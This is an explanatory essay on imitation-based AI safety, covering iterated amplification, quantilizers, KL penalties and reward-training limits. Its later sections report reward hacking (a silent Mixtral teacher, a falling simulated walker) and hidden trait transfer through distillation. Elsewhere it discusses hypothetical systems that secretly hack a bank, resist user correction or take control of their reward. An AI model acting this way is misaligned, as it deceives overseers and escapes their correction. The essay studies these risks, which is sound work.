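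The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof did not need the new concepts that mathematicians had expected. In the article, the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues add that the proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

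Other solutions also put old ideas to new uses. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite tricks, replacing a geometric object with a related one from another field. He found it in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" and called both solutions deeply creative.

These accounts fit Byrnes's observation but make it less of a limitation. If known ideas are enough to solve a problem that experts thought needed new ones, a system can perform well beyond any individual mathematician without inventing concepts. It needs to draw on a very large number of existing ideas and identify which ones fit together, which is closer to what Abreu and colleagues call selection and generalization than to years of learning.

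The results are also relevant to the debate about notes. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and this proof relies on two other new results from the release. New knowledge can therefore accumulate in writing. But those two results concern established concepts, so using them is easier than learning linear algebra from scratch.

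In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, produced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Earlier in the year, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people valued such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, in late November, the proof was still too long and rough to tell whether it contained new ideas of wider use. If it does contain such ideas, Byrnes's observation no longer holds, although his argument about imitation might.

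Imitation alone did not produce these results. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in computing time spent on each problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a later model's attempts at research problems in February 2026 as building on that work. The October model was very probably trained the same way, with pretraining on human text followed by reinforcement learning, though these accounts cover only its predecessors. Its success is weak evidence about whether a pure imitator could learn like a person, because reinforcement learning changes the weights in response to results.

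### The cost of copying irrelevant details

Imitation might also be an inefficient way to reach a given level of ability. In the discussion of Cohen's proposal to imitate a household, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that a copy has to reproduce many things about a person that don't help with the task, such as individual biases or the memory that a particular picture happens to bring back. A system trained for reward can model people in only as much detail as the task requires. He pointed out that systems trained for reward had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had.

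Suppose a programmer's record contains 200 choices of variable names for every decision that determines whether the program works. If the copy could improve its prediction of each choice and decision by the same amount, the names together would count 200 times as much in the usual training objective. Training would therefore mostly teach the copy the programmer's taste in names. Designers could tell the system to ignore names, but Dai worries that nobody knows which parts of a person can be left out without making the copy unsafe.

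Cohen disagreed that the copy was at such a disadvantage. It has to predict the person only in situations it will face, whereas a system that plans must also predict what would happen after actions it decides against. Designers can also choose how much accuracy to trade for speed. He accepted that reward training needs far less data and intelligence than imitation for chess, which hardly involves modeling people, and somewhat less for driving. But he saw little difference for tasks where a system has to anticipate people's reasoning.

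The argument from irrelevant details is strongest for technical work. A proof is valid regardless of who wrote it, so effort spent copying a mathematician's style is wasted. The argument is weaker when the task is to answer letters as a particular person would, because style is then part of the task.

### Imitation with and without reward training

In chess, training by reward has produced a much stronger player than imitation has. The imitators that Zhang and colleagues trained stopped at a rating of about 1500, while AlphaZero, which played against itself and was rewarded for winning, far surpassed the champion chess programs of its time. Chess suits reward training unusually well because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine who won.

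A system can rarely learn a language task from reward alone. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in every 100 tries will have about ten successes to learn from, while one that solves it once in a billion tries will almost certainly have none. Imitating human text raises the success rate enough for reward training to begin. Byrnes thinks imitation still supplies most of the ability of today's models, even after extensive reinforcement learning.

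Progress over the past few years doesn't show how much each contributes. Leech and colleagues recall that five years before the October release, when language models learned almost entirely by prediction, all AI systems struggled with simple grade-school word problems. Since then, developers have added reinforcement learning, but they have also used far more data and computing power. Comparing a pretrained model with the same model after reward training, on the same problems and with the same number of attempts, would separate the two contributions better than comparing models from different years.

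Reward training has been most useful where answers are easy to check. Hsu, another member of the OpenAI team behind the olympiad model, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models were very good at problems with a single numerical answer, and that proofs are harder to grade. Many things people want help with are even harder to grade, because an answer can be mostly right, or right but badly worded. Williams says models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding.

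For tasks like that, the reward has to come from people's ratings or an inferred goal, either of which can contain errors, so a developer loses less by using imitation alone. In mathematics and programming, a developer who used only imitation would probably fall far behind competitors who added reward training, regardless of how that training affects the copy's safety.

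## Whether many copies working together stay safe and become more capable

A copy of a person is no more capable than the person, but designers can give the person help before copying them. Arbital's post on apprenticeship learning points out that people can use AI systems while demonstrating a task, so a system that imitates them could be far more capable than they are alone. In Christiano's best-known version of this idea, those AI systems are copies of the person.

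### How amplification works

Suppose a city planner has one day to say whether the city should build a bridge. Alone, the planner can only make a rough guess. With five assistants, they could ask one about traffic, another about construction costs, a third about the riverbed and so on, then combine the answers. In amplification, the assistants are imitators of the planner:

1. Engineers record the planner answering questions alone and train a model, M₀, to imitate them.
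2. The planner answers harder questions by splitting each into five parts, sending the parts to five copies of M₀ and combining the answers.
3. Engineers train a new model, M₁, to imitate the planner working with this help.
4. The planner answers still harder questions with help from copies of M₁, and the cycle repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). This training is called distillation, and researchers often call the whole cycle iterated distillation and amplification.

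Distillation saves a lot of work. M₁ imitates a person with five helpers, and M₂ imitates a person whose five helpers each have five helpers. By M₁₀, the model is imitating a tree of about 12 million workers, although the planner never consulted more than five at a time.

HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is the ideal that this cycle approximates. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgment, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

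A commenter pointed out that more than one machine may fit the definition. If Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, any answer is consistent, because the machine only has to give the same answer as Hugh. The commenter worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. A tree of fixed depth has no such ambiguity, since the copies at the bottom answer without help. But if a model produced a universal answer during training, later rounds could preserve it.

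### The safety argument

The argument that the final model is safe works like a mathematical induction. It needs three claims:

- The first model, M₀, is safe.
- If a model M is safe, a person working with copies of M is safe too.
- If that group is safe, a model trained to imitate it is safe.

If all three hold, every model in the series is safe, no matter how many rounds there are. Here "safe" mostly means what Christiano calls corrigible: honest, cooperative, and willing to help people notice and correct mistakes.

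Mathematical induction holds over any number of steps, but an engineering guarantee can weaken with each round. If each round has a 5% chance of introducing a lasting flaw, the chance of completing ten rounds without one is only about 60%. The risk in each round must therefore be tiny, or later rounds must repair earlier flaws. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a version in which Amp(M) also inspects M whenever the training target changes. The hope is that a person with several copies of a model can catch flaws in a single copy.

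The claim that many copies working together stay safe depends on whether an accurate copy of a decent person is safe. An added difficulty is that each copy spends its time answering fragments of other people's questions.

### How errors add up in a tree

If the bridge question has three levels of helpers below the planner, it takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 answers. When each answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 156 are right only 21% of the time.

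Engineers could have three copies answer each question and take the majority answer. It is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000, so all 156 answers are right 95% of the time.

But copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from slips that affect each copy separately, and half from misconceptions they all share. The whole tree is then right only 45% of the time with a majority vote among three copies on each question, and 46% of the time with a thousand.

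These figures assume that a single wrong answer ruins the result. A planner who receives an absurd traffic forecast may notice and ask again. If a wrong answer makes the answer above it wrong only one time in ten, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 0.01 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or 1.9%, and it stays below 2% however deep the tree is. If a wrong answer makes the one above it wrong four times in ten, the limit is 15% for this tree and roughly doubles with each extra level.

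With five helpers, the person combining the answers has to catch more than 80% of the errors that reach them. The hardest errors to catch are the ones they would have made themselves.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano applies similar reasoning to bad behavior. He supposes that he might have an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million. If three copies vote and their urges are independent, a majority will have the urge about three times in a trillion. But voting would not protect against a clever argument that would persuade him to sabotage the project, because if ten copies heard it, all ten would be persuaded.

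### Splitting a dangerous argument into harmless pieces

Christiano uses "attack" to mean an input that reliably makes someone stop cooperating. He proposes defending against attacks by splitting questions so finely that no copy sees enough of one to be affected.

He measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain random procedure produces Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits. Half of the time, the procedure makes up a larger question and picks one of the parts into which someone would split it. A part that could belong to many questions is therefore likely to come up, which makes it simple. For example, someone might ask when an event happened in order to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish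 flu.

If people split each question into 16 parts, a part is simpler than the original as long as nobody could guess the original from it with probability above 1/32. Repeated splitting then leads to basic questions that can't be simplified further. The group is harder to attack than one person if these questions are simpler than the simplest attack.

Testers could partly check whether any questions act as attacks on a careful person. Someone working full time who tries a random question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people could try 2 million. Christiano expects that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He therefore thinks it would be easy to test the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and he would be surprised if this turned up an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on questions of up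 to about 27 bits, which corresponds to 100 million possible questions, but not on questions of about 100 bits, which corresponds to 10³⁰.

English prose carries very roughly one bit per letter, so 27 bits is enough for a question of about thirty letters. Common questions can be longer, but 27 bits leaves little room for context.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai thinks people may be much easier to attack than this suggests. Image classifiers fail on pictures unlike the ones they were trained on, and he sees no reason why human judgment should be different. He thinks people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and behave badly everywhere around it.

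In one of Dai's examples, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has never faced anything similar, so their intuitions about whether to shut the game down may be unreliable. Careful reasoning can fail too, because some wrong arguments are extremely persuasive. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, which may be enough to resist most human persuaders, but he doubts it would be enough against a much more powerful one.

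Christiano agrees that people behave badly on some inputs, and that most of these weaknesses can't be removed. In his scheme, people serve as trainers, who supply the reasoning that the system copies, and as users, who supply the goals. Developers can choose trainers carefully, train them and limit what they see, but nobody can replace a user with a trained expert. If a user has bad judgment about strange new technologies, a system that faithfully helps them can make things worse.

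Limiting what the trainers see can make the system less capable, as Christiano acknowledges with an example that Dai suggested. Translators learn much of their skill from examples and can't explain it, so they need to see a whole sentence to use it. If no copy sees more than a few words, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and recommend consulting a dictionary.

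Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that people's knowledge of how to be helpful is stored in the same way. To work out what someone really wants, you have to picture that person, weigh their request against their values, and keep them in control. A copy that sees only a fragment will take it too literally. In Dai's example, a user asks for help making money, and the system secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Using small pieces to avoid the attacks that large ones can carry therefore leaves out the knowledge that makes the person helpful.

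The system could learn French, or what people mean by "helpful", from books and from questions to outsiders. Dai replied that ordinary machine learning could learn these things just as well without the tree. The same problem would return, since questions large enough to capture what the outsiders know could corrupt the outsiders too.

In the comments, Christiano classed the bank hack as incompetence. It would instead be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hack because it knew the user would stop it. He expects competent systems to avoid such obvious mistakes and thinks occasional mistakes are tolerable while people can still correct the system. That is less reassuring if nobody detects the hack, because people won't know there is anything to correct. Another commenter thought the open question was whether any size of piece is both small enough to be safe and large enough to produce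 good results.

### Whether good workers make a good organization

Yudkowsky raised a different problem in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. Even if every copy is decent and nobody is fooled, the organization may do something none of them would approve of, because none of them understands what it is doing.

He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. The person can't use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, good people who each carry out one step of a huge computation can't steer its result.

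Yudkowsky imagined workers who each exist for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He thought they could do it only by running a larger program they didn't understand, and that nothing would make that program share their values.

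Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing, and that combining parts doesn't cause this alone. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimize for the wrong thing, then combine them in ways that add ability without introducing misalignment. He thought much of the disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be split into small pieces, and he wanted to settle that question with experiments.

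He also described two ways that a group of well-meaning copies could go wrong. Ideas might spread through the group because they spread easily, whether or not they are good for the user. The copies might also ask a series of questions that look innocent but are dangerous in sequence. For example, one copy might ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values, and another might then ask which behavior is best according to that description. This treats the description as final, much like a goal inferrer with no remaining uncertainty about its estimate. The best behavior might include preventing the user from changing it.

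In the comments on Dai's post, Christiano suggested asking instead what the system should do, given that this is its best guess about the user's values. The answer can then include finding out more. The copies should also reject any plan that would take away people's ability to stop the system. The person at the start of the process therefore needs to be decent and sensible, and also to understand which questions are dangerous.

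### Imperfect copies of imperfect copies

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person, and he considered this the most interesting part of the plan. For example, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it also secretly sends out phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add the signals, because the programmer wouldn't.

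He worried about how quickly this protection disappears as the copy gets worse, which depends on how the copy differs from the original. A copy that behaves exactly like the programmer but is slightly less intelligent still won't add hidden signals. But if all we know is that human judges can't tell the copy from the programmer, it might do anything that human judges can't detect. Later rounds add to the problem because each new model imperfectly imitates a group that already contains imperfect imitations.

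Yudkowsky also repeated the warning he had given with Taylor and colleagues that copying a person can be harder than doing the person's task directly. A system that could imitate people exactly would therefore probably be more capable than the people it imitates, and engineers would need some reason to trust it before the first round began.

Christiano agreed with both points and said his plan doesn't depend on perfect imitation. He hopes imperfect copies will be less competent but not malicious. To make sure, he would have the more capable amplified group examine each new model's reasoning for harmful purposes, and engineers would look for situations in which the model might behave badly. He considers both hard, unsolved problems.

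The third step of the induction therefore requires both imitation and inspection to succeed. The amplified group does the inspecting, so if amplification fails in one round, the check on the next model may also fail.

### An adviser that nobody trusts

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth, who considered HCH and similar schemes unstable, proposed getting extra ability from an adviser instead. In his plan, called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, developers use ordinary training methods to build an adviser slightly more capable than the person, without assuming it is honest. The person consults it under rules designed so that, on average, the advice they accept can't harm them. The developers then train an imitator on records of the two working together. The imitator takes the person's place and consults a slightly more capable adviser, and the process repeats.

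Wyeth illustrated the rules with a gamble. A person can take $6 or draw one of ten mathematical puzzles at random. The gamble pays $10 if a certain binary digit of that puzzle's solution is 1, which we can assume happens half the time. The solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Without help, the gamble is worth $5, so the person should take the $6.

If the adviser solves seven puzzles and all seven pay, the gamble is worth at least $7, even if the other three lose. If the adviser reveals only five winning puzzles, it may have solved the others and kept quiet because they lose. The person can then count on only $5 and should decline. But if the person knows that the other five are too hard for the adviser to solve, its silence about them isn't evidence that they lose, and each still has an even chance of paying. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = $7.50, and the person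 should accept.

Most advice is harder to check than a puzzle solution. Wyeth would therefore start by letting the adviser supply only proofs of statements the person chooses, which a program would check. The adviser can then influence the person only by failing to produce a proof, which conveys one bit per statement. He hoped that researchers could extend the rules to less rigorous advice, but most of the mathematics remained to be done. He estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everything was done right.

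Wyeth later concluded that the plan was probably not workable as it stood. The $7.50 calculation depends on knowing a limit on what a language model can work out, and a reasonable limit is hard to set because the model can do a vast amount of computation during pretraining.

For the distillation step, Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe. Byrnes objected that this step would lose too much ability. He expects a huge loss after even one round because he doubts that an imitator can keep learning as a person does. Developers could give the imitator a separate way to keep learning, but then it would no longer be a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't cover it.

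Wyeth replied that a better imitator could learn the way people learn while being trained only to imitate them. He accepted that current methods aren't faithful enough but expected this to change before AI systems became dangerous. Byrnes thought dangerous systems could come from methods that don't involve imitation, in which case waiting for better imitators wouldn't help.

### Early experiments

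In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the cycle on algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned to solve hard problems by combining its own answers to easier ones, with no outside reward. A short program, instead of a person, split each problem correctly. The experiment supports the training method, but it doesn't test whether a person can split a messy question about a bridge.

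The research organization Ought (2020) tested that part with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims, each with its own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed. The table covers about 50 claims and 2,722 judgments.

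| | Claim alone | Claim with quotations | Claim with smaller claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| True claims accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The researchers also chose the cutoffs for each column after seeing the judgments, which makes the results look better than they would on new claims. With another reasonable cutoff, accuracy in the last column fell to 59%. Ought couldn't tell whether the second level of argument helped.

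The largest arguments averaged 4.2 steps. The judges accepted 42% of the true claims, so if the steps were independent, they passed a sound step about 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 156 steps would almost never pass.

The mistakes also support the worry about shared errors. Under one cutoff, a step passed only if about three quarters of its judges found it more likely than not, yet nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. The judges were different people, so copies of one person would probably do worse.

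Small pieces also hid the context, which is the kind of loss Dai predicted. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did.

### Later tests with language models

Language models have made larger trees practical. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A model that gets one move in 500 wrong will almost certainly fail within the first few thousand. The researchers gave each move to fresh copies of the model and let them vote until one option was three votes ahead. They also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these could signal errors that several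 copies would share.

Voting removed the errors because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move in the puzzle had one right answer, and the copies rarely agreed on a wrong one. Any of these conditions might not hold for the bridge.

Other researchers have let the model decide how to split the work. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab's recursive language models, also from 2025, can write code to search a long text and send parts of it to other copies. In one test, the model had to find all the pairs of entries in a long document that met a condition. GPT-5 scored below 0.1% by itself and 58% with this method. Its helpers couldn't call helpers of their own. The test measured ability and not whether the group remained honest or easy to correct.

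In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues studied whether a model's dispositions survive distillation. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. After training, the second copy named the owl as its favorite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned animals. The effect mostly disappeared when the second model was of a different kind from the first.

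In iterated amplification, each model might well start from the same base model as the previous one. Dispositions, good or bad, could then persist from round to round, and a bad one could persist even if people inspected all the training data and found nothing wrong.

Repeated distillation can also change a disposition by chance. Suppose engineers record the tea drinker for 100 mornings, train a copy that reproduces the frequencies in the record, record that copy for 100 mornings, and so on. The expected share of tea stays at 80%, but the actual share varies by chance from sample to sample, and once a sample contains no coffee, no later copy will make any. Eventually the copies make either tea every morning, with 80% probability, or coffee every morning, with 20% probability.

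Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024 when they repeatedly trained language models on the output of earlier ones. Errors accumulated, and rare content disappeared first. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each round prevented most of the damage. In amplification, the person's contribution to each round could limit errors in the same way, provided they keep doing some of the work themselves rather than just passing on what the model tells them.

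## What happens when an imitator is trained further for reward

When developers train an imitator further for reward, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original imitator. The penalty should stop the model from doing things that the people it copied would never do. How safe the result is depends on exactly what the penalty limits.

### Sampling from the imitator's best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a simple way to combine imitation and reward. It ranks the actions an imitator might take by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), announcing her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. If the AI only maximizes profit, it has no reason to avoid a plan that also crashes the market. A quantilizer with q =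 1% could draw 1,000 plans from an imitator of a human trader and pick one of the ten most profitable at random.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that the added risk has a firm limit. Let p(a) be the probability that the imitator takes action a. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives all other actions a probability of zero, except that an action on the boundary gets something in between. No action's probability therefore exceeds p(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

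quantilizer's expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) h(a) = (imitator's expected harm)/q.

If one in a million of the imitator's plans would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 1% crashes it at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds even if those plans are the most profitable, and the designers don't need to know which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm earns more expected reward.

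A smaller q brings more reward but a looser limit on hidden harm. Suppose the imitator's plans earn 5 and do 0.1 of hidden harm on average, for a net value of 4.9. If the top 10% earn 8 on average, a quantilizer with q = 10% has a net value of at least 8 − 0.1/0.1 = 7. If the top 1% earn 9 on average, the guaranteed net value for q = 1% is only 9 − 0.1/0.01 = −1. The post *when to use quantilization* concludes that quantilization beats imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than average.

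The limit applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer with q = 1% makes three decisions in a row, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely (100³), so designers would have to apply the method to whole plans. Hidden benefits can also undermine the guarantee by offsetting hidden harm in the average. If half of a person's actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm, the average is zero, but the top fraction might contain only harmful actions.

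Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the reward didn't match what the designer wanted. Systems that maximized the reward exploited the mismatch every time. For example, a simulated walker that earned reward for leaning forward fell over. Quantilizers trained on the best of the recorded human games did better than these systems at what the designer wanted in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

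### What a KL limit allows

Developers of language models have more often limited the KL divergence. The system in training, or agent, maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL(agent‖imitator),

where a larger λ keeps it closer to the imitator. The intended rule is "don't do anything I wouldn't do". If the imitator never takes an action, the penalty for taking it is infinite, so training rules the action out.

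The protection is much weaker for actions that the imitator takes rarely. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best on this objective:

agent's probability ∝ imitator's probability × exp(reward/λ).

Suppose a plan that the imitator picks one time in a million earns a reward of 1, and every other plan earns 0. The agent picks this plan 2% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with λ = 0.05.

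A fixed limit on the KL divergence has the same weakness. Making a one-in-a-million event certain requires a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.014 nats per token, which is easy to overlook.

A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its imitator, but other policies with the same divergence can be far more dangerous. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million event can become under four kinds of limit, each just loose enough to allow this quantilizer.

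| Limit on the agent | Highest possible chance of the event |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| χ² divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.99 | 99% |

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, regardless of how rare those actions were. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence squares each change in probability and divides it by the original probability, so large increases in the probability of rare actions raise it sharply. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared limits in five test environments where systems could earn a high reward without doing what their designers wanted. A χ² limit often prevented this better than a KL limit. Limiting changes in how often the system reached each situation also worked better than limiting changes in its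 choices within each one.

A KL limit is least useful when the reward can be wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if very large errors are not too rare, an agent can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the imitator, while being no more useful than the imitator. Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving an answer whose reward is 1,000 too high. Raising that chance to 1% adds 10 to the average reward and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. If another answer's reward is a million too high, and the imitator gives that answer one time in 10¹⁸, raising its chance to one in 100,000 also adds 10 to the average reward but only 0.0003 nats to the divergence.

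If large errors are rare enough and unrelated to an answer's real quality, loosening the penalty can instead make the agent more useful. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found scores consistent with large errors being that rare. But they think the errors of real reward models probably do depend on quality.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

A strict KL penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, not to the person. Suppose the imitator matches the person except that, one time in 200, it takes an action the person never takes. KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats, and an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a penalty of zero. But KL(agent‖person) is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that the person never does.

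*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) proves that a better imitator may not solve this in new situations, even if it is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones.

Suppose an imitator is trained on an accountant whose accounts have never held more than a billion dollars. One program in the imitator's list describes the accountant correctly. Another matches the first until a balance passes a billion dollars, then does whatever earns the most reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs because their predictions have been identical so far. The second program is Δ bits longer because it also has to describe the billion-dollar condition, the reward and a search for the best actions. The imitator must therefore give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

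Without further training, an imitator would almost never act on the second program. But once a balance passes a billion, an agent trained for reward can follow that program while adding at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to its total KL divergence from the imitator. If Δ were 20, that would be 13.9 nats, about the same as for making a one-in-a-million event certain. A real search program would need many more bits, but the number doesn't grow with how long the agent runs. Even 1,000 bits, spread over a million actions, comes to 0.0007 nats per action.

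By the theorem, this is possible for any reward and any simple event that has never happened before. It leads to disaster only if the agent can find the best strategy and that strategy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that a real-world agent could get nearly the maximum reward only by taking control of how people reward it. Such an agent could behave normally until something simple and new happened.

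More data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the record gets longer, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. An agent built from Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and plain Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment-rating program scored the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design kept its total KL divergence from plain Mixtral below 10 or 20 nats.

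With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same strategy with moderate success. In both cases, it used most of its KL budget on the first few replies, because Mixtral itself predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent.

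Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent gave empty replies even more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

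If teachers were silent in at least one conversation in 22,000, an agent could copy only those conversations and diverge from real people by at most 10 nats, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data are silent that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. But the experiment tests only part of the theory, because silence is a simple strategy whether or not it earns reward. The result doesn't show that an agent could reach the best strategies for other rewards with as little divergence from the imitator.

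### Limiting the agent to what a person might do

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the distance from an imitator that asks the person when it is unsure, like the one Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. Its probability for an action is the lowest among its plausible models of the person, so it never exceeds the person's own if the correct model is included. Therefore

KL(agent‖person) ≤ KL(agent‖asking imitator).

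Limiting the second distance therefore also limits the first, and the rule becomes "don't do anything I mightn't do". In the accountant example, the correct model gives theft zero probability, so the agent can't steal, however much reward it would bring.

This removes the error that imitation introduces but not the weakness of KL divergence. If the accountant would steal one time in a million, a budget of 13.8 nats still allows an agent that always steals. With q = 1%, a quantilizer based on the asking imitator would steal at most one time in 10,000.

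The agent must also be free to stop and ask for help, because the plausible models may agree on too little for it to act alone. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently for language. One could approximate it with several networks, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

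Critics object that reward extends to new situations better than copied behavior does. People can recognize a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. A limit based on their own behavior could rule out those steps. Defenders reply that if past cases are enough to judge what deserves reward in a new situation, they are probably also enough to judge what behavior would be normal there.

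The critics' examples show that such a limit could make a system less useful. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and expect performance somewhat above the human level but below the best that AI could achieve. The examples are less convincing as an argument about safety, because someone who can see that malaria is gone may not see what else the system did to get rid of it.

### How far reward training moves models

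Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops it on the grounds that such models can move far from their starting point anyway. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward.

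Models trained for reward can stay fairly close to their starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reward training without this penalty to supervised training on example answers. They trained language models on math, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the reward-trained models had changed less and kept more of their earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reward training reinforces outputs the model already produces, whereas example answers can pull it toward outputs it would never have produced.

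*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model's predictions with those of two reward-trained versions of it, at each token of the reward-trained versions' answers to competition math problems. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 98% of tokens for one version, and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO, which had no KL penalty. Where the DAPO version's most likely token differed from the original model's, it was usually still among the original model's top three.

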